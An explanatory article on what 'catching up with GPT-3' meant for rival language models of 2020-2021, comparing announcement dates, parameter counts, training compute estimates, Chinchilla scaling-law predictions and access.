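# What Counted as Catching Up with GPT-3: Parameter Counts, Training Compute, Benchmark Scores and Access

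## GPT-3 and the ways of measuring a rival's distance from it

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model (a program that predicts text). It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside such a program), ten times as many as any comparable model before it. Over the next two years companies in China, South Korea, Israel, the United States and Britain announced models of the same size or larger, and journalists widely reported that they had matched GPT-3. Whether they had, and how long it took them, depends on what is measured and the date from which the time is counted.

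### What went into GPT-3

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-3, a token averages about 0.7 words. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Answering a question or translating a sentence works the same way, because the answer or translation is a likely continuation of the text.

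The model computes the probabilities in a very long calculation that combines the text, converted to numbers, with its parameters. The parameters start at random values. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of real text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has nearly the same design as OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 and is mostly just bigger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters.

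Loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one twentieth gives 3.0. Researchers average this over a long text, and lower is better. They often convert the average to a perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as unsure. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 (a loss of about 3.0) on the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of English text, where the best earlier model without special training had 35.8 (a loss of about 3.6). Brown and colleagues used this collection because of its age. They had meant to report results on several newer ones, but found that GPT-3's training text already contained them.

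OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. About 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from pages that OpenAI had collected by following links, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. OpenAI drew on the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. English made up 93% of the words, which matters when comparing GPT-3 with a model built mainly for Chinese or Korean.

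Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the final training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Brown and colleagues estimated theirs with a short sum. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3:

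6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimate leaves out attention, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the calculation. A computer doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to complete the training run.

When training ends, a model's parameters, also called its weights, stop changing and can be stored as a file. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, too much for the memory of any single AI chip of the time but small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file can run the model without its maker's help. OpenAI kept the file private and let customers send text to the model through a paid online service, or API.

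### How OpenAI tested it

Before GPT-3, teams usually got good results from a language model on a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of worked examples. Each new task needed a new dataset. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and specified the task in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or a question. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

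One zero-shot prompt used to test GPT-3 is "Q: What is 556 plus 497? A:", and the correct continuation is 1053. The few-shot form puts 50 solved problems of the same kind before the question, and the model has to work out from them what sort of answer should follow.

GPT-3 was notable more for this ability to take on a task from a handful of examples than for its size. GPT-2 had shown the ability only weakly, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, while the best fine-tuned system that also had to answer from memory scored 60.5%.

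The results were uneven, though. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, a little above an older fine-tuned model (69.0) and far below the best one (89.0). On one of the eight, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. The team also gave about 80 Americans a mix of short news articles by people and by GPT-3. The readers told them apart 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With a deliberately bad model in GPT-3's place, another group did so 86% of the time.

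OpenAI trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million parameters up to the full 175 billion, all on 300 billion tokens, and ran the tests on each. Three-digit addition gives the sharpest contrast between them. The team generated 2,000 random problems and counted only exactly correct answers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, later used the few-shot scores as an example of an ability that appears abruptly:

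| Version of GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Three-digit addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10^21 | under 1% |
| 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 8% |
| 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 | 80% |

Memorisation probably does not explain the jump. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 addition problems and found 17 of them. The model's mistakes also looked like calculation errors, such as failing to carry a 1.

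Loss, meanwhile, improved smoothly over the same range of sizes. Ganguli and colleagues compared the two to weather and climate: a single day is much harder to forecast than a seasonal average, and a single task is one day. So a rival's loss, even if its developer published it, would not tell anyone whether the model could add. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the first appearance of three-digit arithmetic at the 13-billion version and of four- and five-digit arithmetic at the full model. Those thresholds belong to GPT-3's own recipe. All eight versions trained on the same number of tokens, so size and compute rose together, and the comparison cannot separate one from the other. (Addition is no longer a hard test. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting got 98.4% on addition problems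 marked to 15 significant digits.)

Later models are hard to compare with GPT-3 on these tests because the number of examples in the prompt changes the score a great deal. The full GPT-3 model got 34% of three-digit additions right with no example, 65.5% with one and 80% with fifty. A rival that scored 70% could be ten points behind GPT-3 or 36 points ahead, depending on which GPT-3 score its developer picked for the comparison.

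Test questions can also leak into the training text. OpenAI's team tried to delete them before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. The team then rescored the model on only the questions that didn't overlap with the training text. Most scores barely changed, but the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell by three points, and the team marked that result with an asterisk.

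### Five ways to measure the distance

The simplest measure is the time between GPT-3's appearance and the rival's. But each model has several possible dates, including the end of training, the publication of the paper and the opening to users. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on GPT-3 and similar models by the think tank Rethink Priorities, includes an estimate that OpenAI could have published four months sooner than it did. Counting from that earlier date adds four months to every rival's lag.

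Parameter count measures a model's size. Developers like to announce it, and comparing it requires no testing, but it doesn't reflect how much text the model trained on. It also favors sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, whereas a dense model such as GPT-3 uses all of them. Ganguli and colleagues left sparse models off their timeline of GPT-3-scale systems because a single number describes a sparse model's size poorly.

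Training compute depends on both the size of a model and the amount of text it processes, so models of very different sizes can need similar amounts of compute. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, took about as much compute to train as the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, because it processed two trillion tokens.

Benchmark scores compare what the models can do. Two models have benchmark parity when they score about equally well on the same tests under the same conditions, and this is probably closest to what most people mean by catching up. As the addition scores show, the test conditions matter a lot.

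Access means who can use a model and on what terms. At the most restricted level, outsiders can only read about the model in a paper or press release. An API lets them use it on the owner's terms, and published weights let them run and alter it themselves.

A rival can match GPT-3 on one of these measures and be far behind on another. Suppose that a company announces a model with 180 billion parameters in June 2021, having trained it on 50 billion tokens. The model has caught up with GPT-3 in size within 13 months, but by the six-operations rule its training took 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's. Suppose also that it gets a quarter of the three-digit additions right with examples in the prompt, and that nobody outside the company can use it. A researcher who wanted a model as good as GPT-3 to run on her own machines would still not have one.

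### Why the length of the lag matters

People interested in the number mostly want to know how long a lead in AI lasts. Rethink Priorities argued that the spread of models and know-how affects who leads, by what margin, and how many developers are close enough to take the lead. A developer two years ahead has time for some months of safety testing before a release, but one four months ahead may feel that it does not.

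The lag also bears on whether secrecy delays rivals. OpenAI published most of its method but withheld the weights. Rethink Priorities thought the four-month delay before publication probably slowed similar models significantly, but didn't estimate by how much. It guessed that without the papers on GPT-3 and on the scaling laws behind it, the regularities that link loss to model size, data and compute, another developer would have reached one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. That range is wide enough to justify either publishing at once or holding back.

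Keeping a method secret delays rivals who have the money and staff to train a large model but do not know that it is worth doing, while withholding the weights delays everyone who could run such a model but could never afford to train one. The first delay would show up in the training dates and scores of rivals' models, and the second in the record of who had access to such models.

The same questions arise in 2026 when comparing open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Barry found a longer gap for cyber security alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from a closed model's score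 to the first open-weight release to reach it, and on December 3 put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that deciding whether American companies could safely slow down requires knowing what the gap would become if they did. Part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That part depends on what the leading companies release and how well they guard it, and today's lag in months does not separate it from what Chinese developers could do alone.

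## Announcement dates and parameter counts

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Between April and December 2021, eight developers or partnerships each announced a model with more parameters.

| Model | Developer | Country | Announced | Parameters | Type | Main language | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | China | April 2021 | 207 billion | Dense | Chinese | 10–11 |
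| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 25 May 2021 | 204 billion | Dense | Korean | 12 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | China | 1 June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Sparse | Chinese and English | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 11 August 2021 | 178 billion | Dense | English | 14 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | October 2021 | 245 billion | Dense | Chinese | 16–17 |
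| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | United States | 11 October 2021 | 530 billion | Dense | English | 16 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Britain | December 2021 | 280 billion | Dense | English | 18–19 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | December 2021 | 260 billion | Dense | Chinese | 18–19 |

The dates for Naver (South Korea's largest internet company), AI21 Labs and Microsoft come from the companies' own announcements. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported the launch of Wu Dao 2.0 on the day of BAAI's annual conference, and Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the work, gives the same month. The other four dates come from the developers' research papers and are accurate only to the month, so the table gives a range for the lag.

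A sparse Google model with 1.6 trillion parameters passed GPT-3 in total parameter count in January 2021. Among announced dense models, GPT-3 remained the largest for a little under a year, until PanGu-α, a mainly Chinese-language model. The first larger dense model for English, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, came 14 months after GPT-3, and the first from another American developer came 16 months after.

### A timeline of the dense models

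Ganguli and colleagues drew a timeline of public disclosures of dense language models with 100 to 530 billion parameters. It shows a burst of announcements beginning about a year after GPT-3. They list nine models: the seven dense ones in the table above, plus LaMDA and FLAN, two Google models that were smaller than GPT-3. They left out sparse models, models that handle images as well as text, and models for writing computer code. Wu Dao 2.0 is not on the list, and would have been excluded both because it is sparse and because it handles images.

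A model enters the timeline when its developer announces it publicly, however much training it has had and whether or not anyone outside can use it. Not every entry was trained from scratch. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021), the paper on Gopher, describes FLAN as a model that Google fine-tuned to follow instructions, which is a much smaller job.

Ganguli and colleagues inferred from the number of announcements and the range of countries that the economic incentives to build such models and the prestige incentives to announce them were "quite strong". Their economic argument is that scaling laws let a company calculate in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how much its loss will fall. If a valuable product, such as a search engine, improves as the loss falls, the company can also estimate the return, which makes a large training run easier to justify than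 most research. The prestige of a very large model gives its maker publicity, helps it recruit scarce researchers and sell unrelated services, and can serve national pride.

The announcements fit the prestige half well. Naver said that HyperCLOVA would give Korea "AI sovereignty", and Du wrote that big parameter counts attracted attention, which helped BAAI and OpenAI with hiring and business. In an article on HyperCLOVA, VentureBeat reported that some experts saw such models as prestige projects that demonstrated existing techniques on a larger scale. The timeline gives less support to the economic half. A count of announcements doesn't show whether developers wanted the model itself or the publicity, and it includes only developers who succeeded and chose to tell people. The year before the burst of announcements may also be how long the work took. Naver switched on the supercomputer it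 used for HyperCLOVA in October 2020, seven months before it announced the model.

### Size as a ranking

Naver compared its model's 204 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion and explained that a model with more parameters can process more information and perform more tasks. That is roughly right within OpenAI's own family of eight models, because OpenAI trained them all on the same number of tokens, but it may not hold for two models from different companies in different languages. The Korean press report *Naver unveils first 'hyperscale' AI platform* repeated the comparison and added that GPT-3 was considered the most powerful language tool yet developed.

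Wu Dao 2.0 drew the biggest claims. The South China Morning Post wrote in its headline that BAAI's researchers "surpass Google and OpenAI", and Feng, in *US-China tech war*, compared the model's 1.75 trillion parameters with the 1.6 trillion of Google's January model. Engadget, in *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*, described Wu Dao 2.0 as seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could, and more. Some writers were more cautious. The Next Web added the subheading "Size isn't everything" to *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021), and Du remarked that the numbers weren't the full story before giving them. Du then described smaller models from the Wu Dao project beating image models from OpenAI and Google, but no victories over GPT-3.

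On 11 August 2021 the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*, reported AI21's claim that its Jurassic-1 model was "three times more powerful than GPT-3". The next sentence gave the model's size as 178 billion parameters, "slightly higher" than GPT-3's, a difference of 1.7%. Globes named no measure on which the model was three times as powerful. In its press release that day, AI21 claimed only that the model was slightly larger, and Yoav Shoham, one of its two chief executives, told Globes that the company had equaled GPT-3 and was better in certain areas. VentureBeat, in *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, ranked Jurassic-1 by size, three billion parameters above GPT-3 but below PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wu Dao 2.0. The list included Wu Dao 2.0, a sparse model, alongside the dense ones.

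Developers also tended to choose a category in which their own model came first. AI21's launch post, *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, called Jumbo the largest model "ever released for general use by developers", which excluded larger models that developers could not use. In *Yuan 1.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) called their model "the current largest singleton language model", using "singleton" to mean dense. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) described theirs as the largest Chinese dense model.

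In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021), Microsoft described its model as the largest and most powerful "monolithic" (dense) model, with three times the parameters of the largest existing model of that type. That ratio holds for GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, but it is 2.6 for PanGu-α, which Huawei had announced six months earlier with 207 billion parameters.

In a report on Chinese language models, policy analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also used parameter counts as a "rough proxy for performance", reasoning that performance follows scaling laws. This was one of two approaches that led them to conclude that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. They cited PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 as larger models that had appeared within a year of GPT-3, but Inspur's paper on Yuan 1.0 came out at least 16 months after GPT-3's.

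### What a parameter count is good for

The parameter count is a good guide to how much memory a model needs, if one knows how the developer stores the numbers. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports that storing the model takes about 750 gigabytes. That is more than twice GPT-3's 350, though the model has only 18% more parameters. The number format explains most of the gap. The GPT-3 figure assumes two bytes per parameter, and 750 gigabytes is about what 200 billion parameters take up at four bytes each. The AI processors of the time had around 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory each, so PanGu-α needed at least about 20 of them.

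Training a model takes several times more memory than storing it, because the training program also keeps a running record of how to adjust each parameter. Gopher's parameters took two bytes each, and the program kept two other numbers of four bytes each for every parameter. At ten bytes per parameter, 280 billion parameters need 2.8 trillion bytes, the 2.5 tebibytes that Rae and colleagues report. Each core of DeepMind's chips had 16 gibibytes of memory, so the job needed at least 160 cores, not counting the memory for intermediate results.

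Engineers have to split a large model across many chips, which is much of the difficulty of training one. For Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and NVIDIA spread each copy of the model over 280 chips. They divided its 105 layers into 35 consecutive stages of three layers and split each stage across eight chips. They then trained many copies in parallel on different text.

The chips constantly pass results to one another, and a chip is idle while it waits for another's results. Adding layers lengthens the chain of stages and the idle time. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues gave Yuan 1.0 fewer, wider layers than GPT-3, using 76 instead of 96. A dense model of more than 175 billion parameters is thus decent evidence that its developer has the chips and engineers for this kind of training.

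The size of a dense model also determines much of the computing power needed to run it. At two operations per parameter, reading one token takes 350 billion operations for GPT-3 and 1.06 trillion for Megatron-Turing NLG. Andrey Kurenkov, then a Stanford doctoral student, estimated in Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* that just running GPT-3 would take dozens of GPUs.

The parameter count is a much poorer guide to how well a model works. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, training data and compute to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss falls predictably when all three increase together in the right proportions, but a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, for example, is larger than GPT-3 but was trained on 180 billion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion. The scaling laws that GovAI relied on therefore support ranking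 models by size only where developers have also scaled up data and compute. The quality and language of the training text also matter, and neither affects the parameter count.

Kurenkov warned in 2021 that the larger rivals were not necessarily better than GPT-3, and that a notable improvement might need ten times as many parameters. No dense model in the table has much more than three times as many as GPT-3. Jurassic-1 Jumbo has only slightly more, and *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from the month of the model's release, described this as the interesting thing about it. Earlier trends had suggested that any successor to GPT-3 would be at least ten times larger.

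### Dense and sparse totals

Wu Dao 2.0 is the only model in the table that reached ten times GPT-3's size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, the usual kind of sparse model, which contains many blocks of parameters called experts. A small routing component picks one or a few experts for each token, and the rest are not used for that token. A developer can therefore add experts to raise the total parameter count almost without limit, while the computation per token hardly changes.

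Wu and colleagues wrote that each expert in the mixture-of-experts models of the time had up to 10 billion parameters. If Wu Dao 2.0 consisted of 175 experts with 10 billion parameters each and used one per token, reading a token would take about 20 billion operations. That is about a seventeenth of GPT-3's 350 billion, even though Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters. BAAI's design may well have differed, but the total of 1.75 trillion parameters is consistent with this one.

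The total parameter count still shows how much storage a sparse model needs, because a computer running the model needs access to every expert. At two bytes per parameter, 1.75 trillion parameters take up 3.5 terabytes, ten times what GPT-3 needs. Sparse and dense totals are therefore comparable as file sizes, but not as measures of the computation used to produce an answer or train a model.

Researchers differed over how good sparse models were. *New GPT-3 competitor* rated the sparse models that had passed GPT-3 in size as less powerful than a dense model like GPT-3, but noted that they took much less compute to train. In December 2021, Sun and colleagues wrote that as far as they knew, no sparse model had yet outperformed the dense ones. Wu and colleagues knew of no sparse model that had been tested on zero-shot or few-shot tasks, for which GPT-3 was best known. A few months later, Ganguli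 and colleagues wrote that sparse models often performed about as well as dense ones for similar or slightly less compute.

The last two views are compatible with the first two if a sparse model performs about as well as a dense model trained with the same compute. In that case, a 1.75-trillion-parameter sparse model could be weaker than GPT-3 without this making sparse models a bad idea, and training compute would be a better basis for comparison than parameter count.

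### Announced and finished

The table measures each lag between announcements, but a developer may finish a model long before announcing it. DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021. Rae and colleagues report that the model trained for 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December 2020, and its model card, a standard sheet of facts about a model, gives December 2020 as the model's date. DeepMind therefore had a dense model 1.6 times the size of GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI's paper, so the 18 to 19 months in the table overstate how long it took to build one.

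The seven-month figure is also not quite fair, because it runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. Rethink Priorities' case studies estimate that OpenAI could have published four months sooner, which would mean GPT-3 was ready by late January 2020 and Gopher followed about 11 months later. On that estimate, the lag is 18 to 19 months between publications and roughly 11 months between completions.

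Because DeepMind had not announced Gopher, other companies also unknowingly made false claims about the size of their models. Other developers announced six of the models in the table in the year between Gopher's completion and its publication. When Inspur's team described Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion parameters, as the largest dense model, DeepMind had already had its 280-billion-parameter model for ten months. Microsoft claimed that its model was three times the size of the largest existing dense model, but it was about 1.9 times the size of Gopher. The public record may still have gaps of this kind, because a developer that never published would not appear in it.

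An announcement can also come too early, in which case the table understates the lag. PanGu-α may be an example. In April 2021, Zeng and colleagues reported a final loss for the largest version, which had 207 billion parameters, but they wrote that the loss was still falling when training ended and that their models were "still under-trained". They ran their few-shot tests only on the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. In a paper later that year, Naver's researchers described the training of the largest version as ongoing.

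That paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), raises a similar doubt about Naver's own model. Naver had announced HyperCLOVA in May with 204 billion parameters, but the largest of the eight versions covered in the paper has 82 billion, less than half of GPT-3's size. The larger model may have existed in May, but the paper includes no test of it. Jack Clark, who later co-wrote the paper containing the timeline of dense models, called HyperCLOVA notable in his newsletter, as quoted by VentureBeat, but was waiting for technical details before deciding whether it was truly comparable to GPT-3.

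If only a finished and documented dense model counts, the 10 to 12 months suggested by PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA is too short for their developers, and 18 to 19 months is too long for DeepMind. This cannot be corrected across the whole table because most of the other developers announced their models without giving a completion date.

OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 in its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety, and developers of the leading closed models now seldom publish parameter counts. Developers of open-weight models cannot withhold them, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The 2026 comparisons of open-weight and closed models by Epoch AI and Raschka use scores rather than parameter counts.

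## Training compute and what it predicts

Brown and colleagues estimated GPT-3's training compute at six operations per parameter per token. As a formula, that is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats, and C is the total training compute in FLOP. For GPT-3, rounded to 175 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

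On this measure, AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo nearly matches GPT-3. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues report in *Jurassic-1* that they trained it on 300 billion tokens from public sources, partly imitating OpenAI's mix of text. For the main tests in their paper on Naver's 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA, Kim and colleagues used a version trained on 150 billion tokens, which gives less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

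| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.02 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion | 180 billion | 2.6 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
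| HyperCLOVA, 82-billion version | 82 billion | 150 billion | 7.4 × 10^22 | 0.23 |

The token counts for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind.

Yuan 1.0 used more training compute than GPT-3 by Inspur's count, but less by the six-operations rule. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), the GovAI report that also ranked models by size, cites Yuan 1.0 as a Chinese model that surpassed GPT-3 in compute. It gives Inspur's own figure of 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a computer that does a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so Inspur's figure is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a third more than the six-operations rule gives, and GPT-3's figure lies between the two.

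### Checking an estimate against the hardware

The number of chips and the length of the run give a second way to estimate compute. HyperCLOVA is a good test of this method because Kim and colleagues reported both. The 82-billion-parameter version took 13.4 days on 1,024 NVIDIA A100 chips, or 1.19 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP by this gives about 62 trillion operations per second for each chip.

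An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, so a result above that would have meant that one of the reported numbers was wrong. Naver's chips ran at 20% of this peak, which is low but believable, because chips that constantly have to exchange results never get near their peak. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got 117 trillion per second (38%) from the same chip when it trained a 20-billion-parameter model, and Google reached 46% on its own chips with the much larger PaLM.

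The same method is less reliable when the developer has not given a token count, because the estimator then has to guess what percentage of peak speed the chips reached. Ding and Xiao estimated that training Alibaba's PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model, took 427 petaFLOP/s-days, based on 128 A100s running for 35 days. That works out at 95 trillion operations per second per chip, about 31% of peak. At Naver's 20%, the total would be about 280 petaFLOP/s-days.

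### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Compute is useful as evidence mainly because scaling laws relate it to loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted these relationships as power laws. They also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only about 1.8 times as many tokens.

Developers seem to have believed this. The larger models in the table range from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but none was trained on more than 300 billion tokens.

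Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion in March 2022. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier team's training schedules, which did not suit runs of different lengths. To test the finding, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher and clearly outperformed it with a quarter of the parameters.

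Their fitted formula for the loss is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited data. For GPT-3, N^0.34 is about 6,650 and D^0.28 is about 1,635. The size penalty is therefore 0.061, the data penalty is 0.251, and the predicted loss is 2.00.

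The two penalties show that OpenAI could have used its compute better. Adding 1% to the parameters takes as much extra compute as adding 1% to the tokens, since C is six times their product. But 1% more parameters cuts the loss by 0.34% of 0.061, or 0.0002, while 1% more tokens cuts it by 0.28% of 0.251, or 0.0007. A smaller model trained on more text would therefore reach a lower loss with the same compute, and trading parameters for tokens would keep lowering the loss until the two gains were equal.

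The model predicted to reach GPT-3's loss of 2.00 with the least compute has about 15 billion parameters and is trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.141 and its data penalty is 0.172, which again give a loss of 2.00 when added to the constant 1.69. Training it takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
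|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Cheapest equivalent | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10^23 | 0.141 | 0.172 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

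The figure of 15 billion parameters is less certain than the saving in compute. It implies 78 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that matching GPT-3 would take about 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens. That model is twice as large as the 15-billion-parameter one, but training it would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, still about two fifths of GPT-3's compute.

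These are predictions of loss on English web text of the kind DeepMind used, so they can't be compared with GPT-3's loss of about 3.0 on the Penn Tree Bank. Two models with equal loss can also differ on a particular task, such as addition. Some evidence from real models supports the conclusion, though. Amazon's AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022 with a broadly similar balance of model size and training text, beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE.

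Megatron-Turing NLG, from 2021, took 2.7 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, but the formula gives it a predicted loss only 0.01 lower. Nearly all the extra compute went into making the model larger, which could reduce the loss only slightly. Chinchilla took less compute than Megatron-Turing NLG, and its predicted loss is 0.05 lower. Total compute is therefore a good predictor only among developers who split it similarly between model size and training data.

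### How much training PanGu-α had

Huawei's PanGu-α was the first announced dense model larger than GPT-3. Whether it also matched GPT-3 in training compute depends on how many tokens Huawei trained it on, and there are two incompatible figures for that.

Ding and Xiao write that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens. They treat this as a sign that a shortage of compute held back some Chinese models, along with Alibaba's decision to cut PLUG's training from a planned 120 days to 35. By the six-operations rule, 207 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens make 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. (Ding and Xiao's own figures for the run are a little higher, 5.8 × 10^22 in their table and 796 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.9 × 10^22, in their text.)

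The paper by Zeng and colleagues also tabulates the training text, and the five sources add up to about 258 billion tokens. Based on that total, the training compute is 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's.

Most of the 258 billion tokens are counted as the model would process them in training, with repeats included, so the larger number is not simply the size of Huawei's library. The table lists 25.8 billion tokens from public datasets and 3.65 passes through them, which means the collection itself must hold about 7 billion tokens. The same table lists 7 billion tokens for public datasets in the mix for the smaller models. The figures for news articles and e-books work out in a similar way.

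The 40 billion figure appears to come from a chart in which Zeng and colleagues plotted the model's loss against the number of tokens it had processed. They also said the models were under-trained, and Naver later described the run as ongoing, both of which support the figure. Huawei's team also moved half of the 2,048 processors to other experiments partway through the run.

Both numbers could be right if the table describes the full run that Huawei planned and the chart shows how far it had got by April 2021. Later papers from the same group don't confirm this. The abstract of *Pengcheng-PanGu* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) describes a training system that scales to 4,096 processors, twice the earlier number, and 1.1 terabytes of data, the same as in 2021, but gives no token count. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PanGu-Σ*, built Huawei's next large model from the 13-billion-parameter version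 of PanGu-α and compared it with that version. They may have chosen it because the 207-billion-parameter model was little better, or only because the smaller one suited their cluster of 512 processors.

The question is still open, but 40 billion seems the likelier figure for the model as Huawei announced it in April 2021, because it appears to reflect training that had already been done.

If the lower token count is right, the extra parameters helped very little. The formula gives a size penalty of 0.058 and a data penalty of 0.442, for a predicted loss of 2.19. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens has the same predicted loss (penalties of 0.148 and 0.352) but takes 7.0 × 10^21 FLOP, a seventh of the compute. If Huawei did train on 258 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.01, about the same as GPT-3's.

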